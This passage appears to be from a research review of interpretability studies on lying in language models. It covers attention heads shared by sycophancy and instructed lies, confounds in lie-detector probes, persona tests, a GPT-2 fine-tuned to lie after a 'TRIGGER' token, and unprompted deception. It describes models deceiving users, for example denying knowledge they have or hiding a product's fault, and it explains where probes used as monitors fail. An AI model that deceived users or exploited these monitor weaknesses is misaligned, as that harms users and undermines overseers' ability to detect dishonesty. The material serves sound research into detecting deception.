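| Sycophancy | The user suggests a wrong answer and asks if it is correct | The user suggests the right answer and asks if it is correct |
| Judging statements | A false statement | A true statement |
| Instructed lying | An order to lie and assert a particular wrong answer | An order to answer truthfully |

For each task, the paper ranks heads by how much their average output differs between the two kinds of prompt. It then counts how many top heads two tasks share, which would be about one by chance. Across 12 models from five companies, sycophancy and judging statements shared 40 to 87 per cent of their top heads. Sycophancy and instructed lying, compared in seven models, shared 25 to 74 per cent.

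The lower figures for instructed lying aren't very impressive. In Gemma-2-2B, instructed lying shared 6 of its top 15 heads with sycophancy, while a control task that didn't involve judging correctness shared 5.

Patching individual connections between heads gave stronger evidence. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of these connections on the three tasks correlated at 0.97 or more, and the correlations were similar in Microsoft's Phi-4. The three tasks seem to share some mechanisms, but the prompts make it hard to tell what those mechanisms do when the model lies. The instruction to lie includes the wrong answer, so the model can obey by copying it without working out the right one. The honest prompt doesn't suggest an answer, so a head that behaves differently under the two prompts may be responding to the suggested answer or to the word "lie".

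Gemma-2-2B uses the same 13 attention heads in sycophancy and in judging factual statements. With these heads switched off, the model agreed with mistaken users 81 per cent of the time, up from 28 per cent, while its accuracy on factual statements barely changed, from 69 to 70 per cent. The paper concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge.

This is the opposite of what Huan and colleagues saw when they removed heads, which made the model more truthful. It also doesn't hold for every model. Qwen3-8B agreed with mistaken users every time, and switching off its shared heads reduced that agreement by 61 percentage points. Its factual accuracy stayed at 50 per cent, but that is no better than guessing, so it isn't evidence that the model's knowledge survived.

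The paper also uses the logit lens to look for an override. It measures how much the lens scores differ between trials where the model corrected the user and trials where it agreed. The difference peaked before the last layer in Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, but not in Llama-3.1-70B. The paper interprets the early peak as the model finding the right answer and then overriding it. But if the model had found the right answer in both kinds of trial and overridden it in only one, the difference should have been small at first and grown towards the end.

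Despite its title, the paper uses "lying" for a signal that separates true from false assertions, which is "not a claim about phenomenal knowing or intent". With this definition, its results are compatible with the contrast account, in which a model also has to process whether a statement is correct.

### What does switching off a head show?

If switching off 12 heads makes a model tell the truth, those heads don't necessarily carry its decision to deceive. Deleting "Tell a lie" from the prompt has the same effect, and those words aren't the model's decision. The heads may only carry the instruction to where the model computes its answer, so that without them the model answers as if it had never read the instruction.

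The other results from Huan and colleagues make this a serious possibility. Information from the word "lie" reaches the template tokens at about the depth of some of the important heads, and blocking it from reaching them also disrupts the lie.

For the same reason, the fact that the model answers "Canberra" again doesn't show that it was representing Canberra while it lied. It may retrieve the capital only when the instruction no longer leads it to a different answer.

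Patching is ambiguous too. The honest and lying runs in the experiment by Campbell and colleagues had different system prompts and usually led to different answers, so the 46 heads might carry the instruction or the chosen word. Patching between runs about different statements could separate these possibilities. Suppose a model told to lie about "Canberra is the capital of Australia" answers "false". This is what it should answer after researchers replace the heads' outputs with those from another run:

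| Source of the heads' outputs | If they carry the instruction | If they carry the statement's truth value | If they carry the output word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest run, "Canberra is the capital" | "true" | "false" | "true" |
| Honest run, "Sydney is the capital" | "true" | "true" | "false" |
| Lying run, "Sydney is the capital" | "false" | "true" | "true" |

Campbell and colleagues' patch, which corresponds to the first row, usually produced the truthful answer, so the heads can't be carrying only the truth value. Running the patch in either of the other rows would help show whether the heads carry the instruction or the output word.

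If the heads turned out to carry the instruction, researchers could test whether they carry a decision by making the instruction conditional, for example "Lie about cities, but tell the truth about animals". Every prompt would then contain the word "lie", so heads that carry a decision to answer falsely should behave differently for cities than for animals, while heads that only pass on the word should not. Jayabahu's game, in which the model should deceive a rival but not an ally, has a similar structure.

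Huan and colleagues compared lying only with answering plainly, which doesn't require the model to depart from its usual answer. Another useful test would be to switch off the 12 heads and give the model other unusual instructions, such as answering in French or naming a country's second-largest city. If the model could no longer follow those instructions, the heads wouldn't be specific to lying.

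One of their own results weakly supports this. When the model was instructed to lie, steering it towards honesty at layers 10 to 15 raised the share of honest answers from 20 to 60 per cent. But steering at the same strength slightly lowered its score on a general knowledge test, from 61.3 to 59.7 per cent. Huan and colleagues suggest that lying may overlap with creative or hypothetical thinking.

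Even heads that responded only when the model was about to answer falsely might represent "give the wrong answer here" and nothing about deceiving anyone. Testing this requires an instruction to give the same false answers that doesn't mention lying. Campbell and colleagues tried telling the model to output "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones. The model still gave correct answers to between 81 and 91 per cent of the scientific questions instead of reversing them, so they had few reversed answers to compare with the lies.

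## Can lying be told apart from following an instruction to invert the truth?

In most experiments on instructed lies, the model gives false answers only when the prompt tells it to lie. If researchers find a pattern inside the network that accompanies lying, they can't tell from these data whether it is related to the lie or only to the instruction.

### Why the labels coincide

Each part of the true/false task can be written as a sign. Let t be +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. Let i be +1 if the prompt asks for honesty and −1 if it asks for a lie. Let o be +1 if the model outputs "true" and −1 if it outputs "false". An obedient model repeats the truth value when told to be honest and reverses it when told to lie, so

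o = t × i

The answer is truthful if o matches t, which makes o × t equal to +1, and false if they differ, which makes it −1. But

o × t = (t × i) × t = i

because t × t is always 1. In data from an obedient model, "lied" and "was told to lie" are therefore the same label. A probe trained on this label could be detecting either, and collecting more answers from the same model won't help.

A linear probe is also more likely to detect the instruction than the falsity of the answer. To tell from the truth value and the output word that an answer is false, the probe would have to compare them, which a weighted sum can't do, just as it can't recover the truth from the instruction and the output word. So the probe can only succeed if the network has already compared its answer with the truth and stored the result, or if the probe picks up the instruction or something correlated with it. The instruction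 is always available to detect because the prompt states it.

Real models sometimes disobey. Let k be +1 when the model obeys and −1 when it doesn't. Then o = t × i × k, and

o × t = i × k

so the two labels differ only on disobedient trials. Suppose a model answers 100 questions under an honest instruction, all truthfully, and 100 under an instruction to lie, but tells the truth on 10 of the latter. A probe that detects nothing except the instruction will call all of the second hundred lies. It is right about the 100 honest answers and the 90 lies, so as a lie detector it scores 190 out of 200, or 95 per cent. Its AUROC is also about 0.95. Either figure would look like a success in a published table.

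Only the 10 disobedient answers can reveal this probe's flaw, and 10 is very few. Jayabahu calculates that getting at least 25 trials on which the labels disagree takes about 500 trials if the labels agree 95 per cent of the time and 2,500 if they agree 99 per cent of the time. If the model always obeys, the labels never disagree, so no number of trials is enough.

He tried the check on his own game, in which a model hides a secret bit from rivals. He trained probes to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions, using four wordings of each, and tested them on a fifth. He then looked only at answers given under the deceptive instruction and checked whether the probes gave lies higher deception scores than truthful answers that disobeyed the instruction. Only two of the five wordings produced enough lies and enough truthful answers to compare. The AUROC was 0.607 for one, little better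 than chance, and 0.080 for the other, where the probe usually rated the truthful answers as more deceptive.

Disobedient trials are also unusual in other ways. A model may tell the truth despite an order to lie because it misread the prompt, or because it made two errors that cancelled out. A model can also answer falsely about half the time without having partly learned to deceive. Two of Jayabahu's reward-trained models did this with rivals because they gave every rival the same answer, which was true or false depending on the secret bit. He recommends reporting the rate of false answers separately for each value of the bit, which would reveal this pattern.

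Putting the order to lie in every prompt, with a condition for when it applies, removes one confound but introduces another. Jayabahu's instructed models, for example, were told to lie only to rivals. The word "lie" then no longer distinguishes the honest trials from the deceptive ones. But if a model obeys, it lies exactly when it is talking to a rival, so the experimenter can't separate the effect of lying from the effect of talking to a rival.

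### Probes trained on the instruction

Some of the best-known lie detectors come from data of this kind. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues placed true statements after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to be untruthful, then looked for the direction along which the paired activations differed most. They could use this direction to identify the instruction in a new example with more than 90 per cent accuracy. They called it an honesty vector and suggested using it to detect lies, but this test measured only how well it detected the instruction.

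Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a logistic regression probe on almost the same data, with "dishonest" in place of "untruthful". As Jayabahu points out, the responses in this training set are true statements that the researchers inserted, so the set contains no lies. In the notation above, o × t is +1 throughout and only i varies.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* defends this construction. Its probe uses the same statement after both instructions and ignores the last five tokens of each, so its input might include "The blue whale is the" but not the next word, "largest" or "smallest". The probe therefore can't use the truth of the statement, and the paper concludes that the probe must rely on the model's internal representation of intent, as shaped by the system prompt.

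The first half of this argument is right. In such data, the instruction agrees with the falsity of the statement exactly half the time, however many of the statements are false, as Jayabahu's formula confirms. But even with falsity excluded, a probe could still be detecting the instruction, or the general fact that the conversation is about dishonesty, rather than intent. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged, in a passage Jayabahu quotes, that their probe partly depends on whether "the scenario [is] deception related".

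The wording of the instructions also seems to matter. Jayabahu's probes told the two instructions apart on inserted responses with AUROCs of at least 0.989. In a version that tested them on new rounds of the game with new wordings, the AUROCs were between 0.66 and 0.95. That version also had less training data, which may account for some of the drop.

Researchers still use the instruction as a label. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, from September 2026, labels spontaneous responses by having a language model judge their content, but labels instructed responses by their system prompts. Huan and colleagues make the link part of their definition:

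P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent)

The "intent" here is a property of the prompt, which either tells the model to mislead or gives it a goal that misleading someone would help it reach. If the model knows the answer and gets it wrong under such a prompt, this counts as a lie. This is a reasonable way to count false answers, but it can't show whether the model had an intention of its own.

### Something that goes with truth

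Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) raised a more general version of this objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, citing the trouble that truth probes have with negation. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers for LLaMA 30B, an early model from Meta, and found that accuracy on scientific statements fell from over 80 per cent to about 40 per cent when the statements were negated.

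They then made the test much easier by training new classifiers on data that included the ordinary versions of the same scientific statements, along with 550 negated statements about companies. The classifiers had therefore seen both the facts and the word "not", but not together. They still got only 53 to 60 per cent of the negated scientific statements right. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifiers had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

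This result doesn't show that the network has no representation of truth. Bürger and colleagues later found that training on statements with and without "not" can separate a general truth direction from one that reverses under negation. The problem came partly from the training data, and better data could partly fix it. For lie detectors, better data would mean examples where the falsity of an answer doesn't correlate with the instruction, or with anything else the probe might detect instead.

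### Flat-earthers and phrenologists

von Klinski and colleagues built a large test of this kind around characters who deny basic facts. They used 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a phrenologist, a citizen of the Federation from *Star Trek*, and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The system prompts were short, for example "You are a staunch flat-earther." They described who the model should be but weren't allowed to tell it how to answer the questions.

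For each persona, the researchers collected questions on which its beliefs conflict with reality, such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and revised many of these questions. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered every question once as the ordinary assistant and once as the persona. The researchers kept a question only if all three models gave the right answer as the assistant and clearly contradicted it as the persona, and the first author checked the results by hand. This left 1,486 questions and 8,916 answers.

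They counted the persona's answers as lies because the answers contradict the model's default belief. The data are useful even if one disagrees, because the answers are false, the model produced them itself, and no prompt mentions lying.

The researchers scored the answers in two ways. In the first, each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it. A probe can do well here by distinguishing "You are a staunch flat-earther" from "You are a helpful assistant", without detecting anything about the answer. In the second, the researchers prefilled both answers under the persona's prompt, so a probe that detects only the prompt cannot distinguish them and should score 0.5.

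They ran eight probes from earlier work, an adapted version of one of them, and a new probe of their own. Besides the truth probes and the two that learned from honest and dishonest instructions, the earlier ones were:

- a probe for stories in which a character has a reason to be honest or to deceive, also from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues
- a probe from Cooney and colleagues, which reads the activations when the model answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?"
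- a probe by Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave, which learned from nearly 130,000 truthful and dishonest replies, paired so that both replies in a pair follow the same prompt
- two probes that each compare "yes" and "no" as answers to a single question, either "Are you a helpful AI?" or "Are you being deceptive?"

These are the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B. A high score means the probe ranks true answers as more truthful. The last three columns come from further tests.

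| What the probe learned from | Personas, original prompts | Personas, same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
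| Role-play stories | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Paired replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe from von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

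Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438 when both answers followed the same prompt, which is close to what we would expect if it had mostly been detecting the prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe, which was trained on answers given under honest and deceptive instructions, fell further, to 0.328. The three probes whose training prompts were the same for true and false answers fell by no more than 0.021, although one of them was already poor.

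This pattern fits the algebra but has exceptions. Zou and colleagues' probe was trained on nearly the same data as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe but scored 0.824, so on Llama it must detect something besides the prompt. On Gemma 3, the same method fell from 0.982 to 0.201. On Gemma 4, the probe for statements in a chat fell from 0.672 to 0.215, although its training prompts never varied.

When the researchers put the same pairs of answers under the ordinary assistant's prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 and the dishonest-instruction probe scored 0.819, so prefilling did not cause the problem.

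### Likelihood, belief and compliance

A probe that detected only the prompt would score 0.5 when the prompt is constant, so prompt detection can't explain scores as low as 0.201 and 0.328. To score that low, a probe has to detect something that true answers have less of than false ones. von Klinski and colleagues suggest that this is because a true answer is out of character for a flat-earther. It's less likely than the false answer the model gave, it contradicts what the persona believes, and it disobeys the instruction to be that persona. In ordinary conversations, true answers tend to be the opposite in all three respects, so a probe could easily detect any of these properties instead of truth.

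Separate tests cover likelihood, persona belief and compliance. In the likelihood test, the model plays a quiz that awards a point for every factually incorrect answer. After 16 rounds, nearly all answered incorrectly, the model assigns a higher probability to a wrong answer than to a right one. In the persona-belief test, the system prompt states that Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The compliance test is the one with the sum in brackets.

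Several of the earlier probes passed the first two tests, but on Llama all except the often inverted "Are you being deceptive?" probe scored below 0.4 on compliance. Two of the nine earlier probes scored above 0.5 on compliance on Gemma 3, and five did on Gemma 4, some of them barely. The "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests on Gemma 4, with AUROCs of at least 0.990, but scored 0.171 when both persona answers followed the same prompt. von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign of further confusions they haven't identified.

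Some of the training data might have led the probes to confuse truth with compliance. The probe for statements in a chat was trained on examples in which the user says "Please state a fact" and the model's turn contains a true or false statement. A false statement doesn't do what the user asked, so every lie in this data also disobeys the user. The instruction-trained probes have the same problem, though less obviously. Their inserted responses are true even after an order to be dishonest, so the "dishonest" examples are the disobedient ones. This follows from the formula o × t = i × k, which reduces to i = k when every response is true. Cutting off the last five tokens should weaken the effect, since the model often can't yet predict whether the response will be true.

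This can't be the whole explanation, because the "Did you lie?" probe was trained on answers the model gave in response to the instructions, and it still scored 0.141 on compliance. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest a cause in the models themselves. Developers train chat assistants to be honest, so a dishonest statement usually violates a standing instruction. The network may therefore represent dishonesty and disobedience in similar ways.

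### Training on disobedient truths

Von Klinski and colleagues train their new probe on the same kind of simple facts as the older truth probes, about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. A third of the training examples are ordinary factual statements and a third are negated ones. In the rest, the system prompt reads "No matter the question, always answer with No", and the user asks something like "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?" The researchers prefill both "Yes" and "No", and label "Yes" as honest because it's correct.

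A probe that detected only compliance would get the first two-thirds of this data right and the last third wrong. One that detected likelihood would also fail on the last third, because the models gave more than 99 per cent of the probability to the wrong answer they were told to give. To fit all of the examples, the probe has to detect something that correlates with factual correctness whether or not the answer follows the instruction.

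The method worked well. When both persona answers followed the same prompt, the probe scored 0.976 on Llama, 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. The perfect scores on the three extra tests are less surprising, because the researchers designed the training data to separate truth from likelihood and compliance. The persona results matter more because the training data contained no personas.

The researchers also rebuilt the probe one step at a time, starting with the original truth probe, which scored 0.607 on the personas under a shared prompt. Reading the activations at the token that ends the model's turn, instead of at the end of the statement, raised this score to 0.898. Putting the training statements into a chat made little difference. Adding the disobedient answers raised the persona score to 0.975 and the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000.

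Sturgeon and colleagues' probe scored only claims in the user's turn. These results cover claims in the model's own turn, where the model had generated the false ones itself. The facts were still readable, so a model that says the Earth is flat hasn't simply adopted a flat-earther's view of the world.

The evidence is weaker for some fictional characters. Gemma 3's score for a wizard from the *Harry Potter* books was only 0.693 when both answers followed the wizard's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues think the training text describes fictional worlds like this one in so much detail that facts about them become entangled with facts about ours. If so, a model playing a wizard may come closer to believing what it says than one playing a phrenologist.

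The new probe doesn't show whether the network represents a false answer as deceit. It was trained to label "No" as deceptive when the system prompt had ordered the model to say "No" to everything, and nobody would regard that as an attempt to mislead someone about oxygen. The probe detects whatever these answers share with false statements about Krasnodar or the Spanish word for "island", and the obvious candidate is that they are all incorrect. Like Lampinen and colleagues' probe, it reads the activations only after the answer appears, so it can't show that the model recognised the falsehood beforehand.

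A statement can also be deceptive without being false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, argues that lie detectors built from truth probes assume that deceiving is the same as lying. He tested three models that anyone can download and found that some could reliably deceive with misleading statements that weren't false. Suppose a customer asks whether a heater with a known fault is safe, and a chatbot replies that thousands of families own one. If this is true, the reply contains no false statement for a probe to detect.

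### A wrong answer for a good reason

A better test would compare lies with wrong answers that someone requests for an innocent purpose. Researchers could ask a model to lie to a user about whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, and separately ask it for a wrong answer to the same question so that a teacher can check an automatic marking program. The statement, the output word and the need to reverse the truth are the same in both cases, so t, i and o have the same values. The cases differ in whether anyone is supposed to believe the answer.

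Nobody seems to have published a comparison of lying and instructed inversion in language models, although several experiments contain part of it. In Lampinen and colleagues' "opposite day" experiment, a model reversed its answers as part of a game. Von Klinski and colleagues' quiz, which rewards wrong answers, also involves no deception, because the user's turn states the correct answer before the model replies. But neither experiment compared these answers with ordinary lies about the same questions. Psychologists came closer in the brain-imaging study where people deceived others in one condition and always gave the opposite answer in another.

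On Llama, the "Did you lie?" probe ranked every wrong answer in the quiz as less truthful than the right one (AUROC 1.000). von Klinski and colleagues count this as a success because they want a probe that detects falsehoods. For a probe meant to detect lying, it looks more like a false alarm. The probe may be responding to incorrect answers in general, even though its training question was about lying.

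To run the full comparison, researchers should train a probe on lies and honest answers, then apply it unchanged to the innocent wrong answers. A probe trained to separate lies from innocent answers could just learn that one prompt contains the word "lie" and the other contains "teacher". Retraining a probe for each prompt can also produce differences that aren't in the model. Jayabahu tested 14 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals on Llama-3.1-8B. Truth probes that he refitted for each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the rival trials, while a single probe that he fitted only once never fell below 0.875.

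His game also has a way to keep the output word from revealing the answer. In the main version, the prompt assigns a letter to each answer, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and changes the assignment on every trial, so the same letter can stand for a truth on one trial and a lie on the next.

Even with these precautions, innocent wrong answers wouldn't settle the matter alone. A probe that ignored them might have found deceit, or it might only respond to an order to deceive. Two further cases would help: a true answer given despite an order to lie, and a misleading true answer given because the prompt asked for one. This is when each kind of probe should raise an alarm:

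| What the probe detects | Lie, as ordered | True answer despite an order to lie | Wrong answer for the teacher | Misleading true answer, as ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order to deceive | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A false answer | yes | no | yes | no |
| A false answer after an order to deceive | yes | no | no | no |
| An attempt to deceive | yes | no | no | yes |

The third row is there because a linear probe can imitate a deceit detector. A probe that adds evidence of a false answer to evidence of an order to deceive, and responds only when the total is high, will flag ordered lies but not the teacher's wrong answers. Someone who tested only those two conditions would think the probe had detected deceit.

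A model's true answer is hardest to interpret when the model was told to lie. Researchers may get very few examples if they wait for the model to disobey. They can prefill the true answer instead, but the model may have been about to lie, and its activations could still reflect this at the first few tokens.

If a probe matched the last row, that would count against the contrast account. On that account, a lie about Canberra and a wrong answer for the teacher come from the same computation, in which the model finds the truth and outputs something else. It would then be hard to explain why the network separates them and groups the lie with a misleading truth. If the probe responded equally to the lie and the wrong answer for the teacher, the override account could still be right, but the model would be more like someone writing wrong options for a quiz than like a liar.

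The four cases cannot distinguish a probe that detects attempts to deceive from one that detects obedience to an order to deceive. Both would flag the ordered lie and the misleading truth but not the other two cases. No further control can separate these probes as long as every deception in the data follows an order, so researchers need models that deceive when nobody has told them to.

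## How does an instructed lie differ inside from a mistake, an unprompted lie and a trained falsehood?

Models also say false things without being prompted to lie. A model may be mistaken about the capital of Australia, or it may hide a product's fault because its goal is to sell. Developers may have fine-tuned it to say "Sydney", in which case it may or may not still represent Canberra as the capital.

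The override account makes a fairly definite prediction about these cases:

| Answer | Order to lie in the prompt | Model has the truth | Model marks its answer as false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | no | yes | no |
| Mistake | no | no | no |
| Instructed lie | yes | yes | yes |
| Unprompted lie | no | yes | yes |
| Trained falsehood that the model now believes | no | no | no |
| Trained falsehood produced as a reflex | no | perhaps | no |
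| Trained falsehood that the model knows is false | no | yes | yes |

Under the contrast account, the model has the truth in the same cases, but the last column is "no" in every row. So a signal that appears in lies but not in mistakes could be the mark that the override account needs, or it could just be the model's representation of the truth. Checking for the signal in honest answers can distinguish the two, because in those the model has the truth but has nothing to mark.

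### Wrong answers and right probes

The row for mistakes is oversimplified, because a probe can sometimes recover the right answer from a model that gets a plain question wrong. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model is asked whether Sting is a police officer. The model's output favours "yes", while a probe of its hidden state favours "no".

They sorted such disagreements into three kinds. In confabulation, the model answers confidently while the probe's output is uncertain. In heterogeneity, the model and the probe are accurate on different questions. They used "deception", in quotation marks, only for cases where the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong.

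Nobody had asked these models to lie, and the probe was often only slightly more accurate than the models' answers. On yes/no questions taken from web searches, GPT-J answered 61.8 per cent correctly and the probe 62.5 per cent. On science exam questions, GPT-J scored 84.1 per cent and the probe 88.6. The gap was wide only on a set of claims written by crowdworkers, where GPT-J scored 50.4 per cent and the probe 71.0. Only on this set did the probe and the answers often contradict each other confidently, and the probe made many errors there too. GPT-J's score was about what guessing would give, and Liu and colleagues suspected that a better prompt would have changed the pattern. GPT-J may have failed to take up the task at all, rather than finding the truth and overriding it.

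A weighted average of the probe's output and GPT-J's own answer scored 90.5 per cent on the science questions, higher than either alone. Each therefore contained information that the other lacked, so the probe wasn't simply detecting a truth that the model then suppressed.

The truth can therefore be readable inside a model that gives a false answer even when the model isn't lying. The instructed lie differs here in behaviour, because the model says "Canberra" again once the instruction to lie is removed, whereas GPT-J gave its wrong answers to the plain question.

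### A liar and a model trained to be wrong

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) looks for an internal difference between lying and being wrong. One version of GPT-2, a small early model, learned to answer questions correctly unless the word "TRIGGER" came first, in which case it gave a wrong answer. A second version learned only the wrong answers. When both give the same wrong answer, its being wrong can't explain any internal difference between them. Nyoma attributes such a difference to the conflict between the first model's answer and what it knows.

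The measure of conflict is called residual rank. At each layer, the activations for a prompt form a table H with one row per token. Any such table can be written as a sum of simple patterns, whose strengths are its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ and so on. Residual rank is the share of the total strength that remains after removing the eight strongest patterns:

RR = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

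Nyoma averaged this over the layers and got the following results for facts held out from training:

| Model | Honest answer, no trigger | Lie after the trigger | Model trained only on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.076 | 0.165 | 0.077 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.082 | 0.178 | 0.078 |

On this measure, the lies score 2.1 to 2.3 times as high as the second model's wrong answers, which look just like honest answers. We would expect this pattern if the measure detects conflict.

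We would also expect this result if the measure were detecting the trigger, since only the lying runs contain it. A table with n rows has at most n patterns, so a prompt of eight tokens or fewer has a residual rank of zero whatever the model is doing. With questions this short, a few extra tokens could raise the measure considerably. Giving the trigger to the second model would have tested whether the trigger explains the result, as would training a third model to respond to it with something harmless, such as the right answer in capital letters.

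Nyoma controlled for length in a newer model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, by padding the honest prompts with repetitions of "Note:". The lies still scored higher on all 20 facts, though the ratio fell from 1.49 to 1.33. The control is imperfect because repeating one word doesn't fully match an instruction made of different words.

The comparison also assumes that the second model doesn't represent the right answers, but it may. It started as the same GPT-2, trained on the same text, and fine-tuning on 25 wrong answers need not have erased what it had learned. If it still represented the right answers, the difference between the models would need another explanation. It's also unclear whether the first model lied reliably. In a later test on GPT-2 small, it averaged 7.7 correct answers on 20 held-out facts even though the trigger was present.

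The rest of the evidence comes from models not fine-tuned to lie. Nyoma told three of them to play a fiction game in which the true answer was wrong, and compared these lies with hallucinations, where the model didn't know the answer and made one up. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, hallucinations also had a higher residual rank than honest answers (0.208 against 0.176), so the measure partly tracked uncertainty. In Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, residual rank averaged 0.117 for honest answers, 0.198 for hallucinations and 0.300 for lies, and all 34 lies scored higher than every hallucination.

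All those lies followed the same role-play template, so the order to lie may explain the gap. A bluffing game addresses part of this problem. The model was still instructed to make the user believe something false, but it could choose the falsehood. In the control game, it had to help a teammate, and the prompt was nearly the same length. Lies again scored higher on all 24 facts for Qwen2.5-7B and all 11 for Phi-3-mini.

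Attempts to control lying with this difference failed. Adding the average difference between lies and honest answers to Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations produced no plausible lies in eight attempts, and subtracting it never restored the truth. All eight had counted as successes under a looser criterion, until Nyoma read the outputs and found answers like "Snowfall" for Everest. There was also little evidence that GPT-2 computed the truth and then suppressed it, since the logit lens recovered the true answer only 5 to 15 per cent of the time.

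*Rift* has a single author and tests small models on a few dozen facts, all of which larger replications could improve on. A harder problem to fix is that residual rank doesn't show what the extra patterns represent. The contrast account also predicts extra patterns, because a model that has to process a fact, an instruction to invert it, and a replacement answer would have more to represent than a model that repeats a wrong answer it has memorised.

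### Saying "I do not know" truly and falsely

A cleaner comparison uses the same words for the honest reply and the lie. For example, a model that says "I do not know the answer" is honest if it doesn't know and lying if it does.

Such denials appear in Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open-weight models, divided into seven datasets. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's default belief. *The Geometry of Lies* reports that probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions perform near chance on most of these datasets when their threshold is set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary answers.

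In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it knows. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, 125 of the 139 lies are such denials, while most of the honest answers claim knowledge. Flagging every denial as a lie, without looking at the activations, would therefore give an AUROC of 0.916.

One detector in *The Geometry of Lies* used the difference between the model's average activations when it played characters who deny things they know and when it played honest characters. The detector flagged 88 per cent of the lies but also 95 per cent of the honest denials, because it responded to how a denial is worded.

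They then built a second direction from knowledge alone. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded private details about real places, and prefilled the same denial after each one. Because the reply is always the same, its wording can't explain the difference between the two groups' averages. They tested this direction on lies and honest denials with matching wording, and compared it with 1,000 random directions. The last column below gives the score that only 2.5 per cent of the random directions exceeded.

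| Model | Best direction from role-play | Knowledge direction | Upper limit for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction works on Llama and Mistral, barely on Qwen, and not on Gemma, for which the researchers had only 34 lies. They controlled the wording but not the questions, so topic or difficulty could contribute to the results. Cooney and colleagues also found labeling errors in the harm-pressure data from Liars' Bench, which is where these denials come from.

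If the result is taken at face value, two models still represent their knowledge of an answer while denying that they have it. This distinguishes a lie from honest ignorance, but both accounts predict it. When every reply is the same denial, the labels "the model knows the answer" and "the denial is false" apply to the same replies. Truthful claims to know the answer would separate the two labels, because the model then has the knowledge but its reply isn't false.

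On Llama's full dataset, which contains many such claims, the knowledge direction had an AUROC of 0.865, but this fell to 0.349 once the researchers removed the part that responds to wording. After that, honest answers, most of which truthfully claim knowledge, tended to rank above the lies, whereas a direction that detected falsehood should have ranked the lies higher. Removing part of a direction can have side effects, but this is roughly how a direction that detected only knowledge would behave.

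### Lies that nobody ordered

Unprompted lies are a better test of the override account, because the model is given the truth but isn't told to lie. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* compared them with instructed lies in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every system prompt described a scenario and stated a fact, which the user then asked about. Some prompts told the model to be honest, to make something up (fabrication), or to leave the fact out (omission). Others only gave it a reason to deceive, and another language model judged whether it had done so.

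For each setting, the experiment computed a direction from honest to deceptive responses. While the model was writing its reply, the directions for instructed and unprompted lies had a cosine of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, where 1 would mean the same direction and chance would give 0.011. The two kinds of lie therefore have something in common, but most of each direction is not shared. For fabrication, a step of length 1 along one direction moves about 0.52 along the other and 0.85 at right angles to it.

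At the last token of the prompt, the cosines were only 0.052 and 0.008. The instruction probably accounts for much of this, because only the instructed model's prompt contains an order to deceive, and the other prompt contains just a motive.

Probes trained on unprompted lies detected instructed lies better than probes trained on instructed lies detected unprompted ones. Scores here are balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained on unprompted lies scored 0.934 on new unprompted lies and 0.980 on instructed lies. Among probes trained on instructed lies, one trained on the replies scored 1.000 on instructed lies, but the best score on unprompted lies was 0.893, from a probe trained on the last token of the prompt. Another probe, which sorted replies into honest answers, fabrications and omissions,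 hardly transferred. After training on instructed lies, it recognised 16 per cent of unprompted fabrications and 39 per cent of unprompted omissions.

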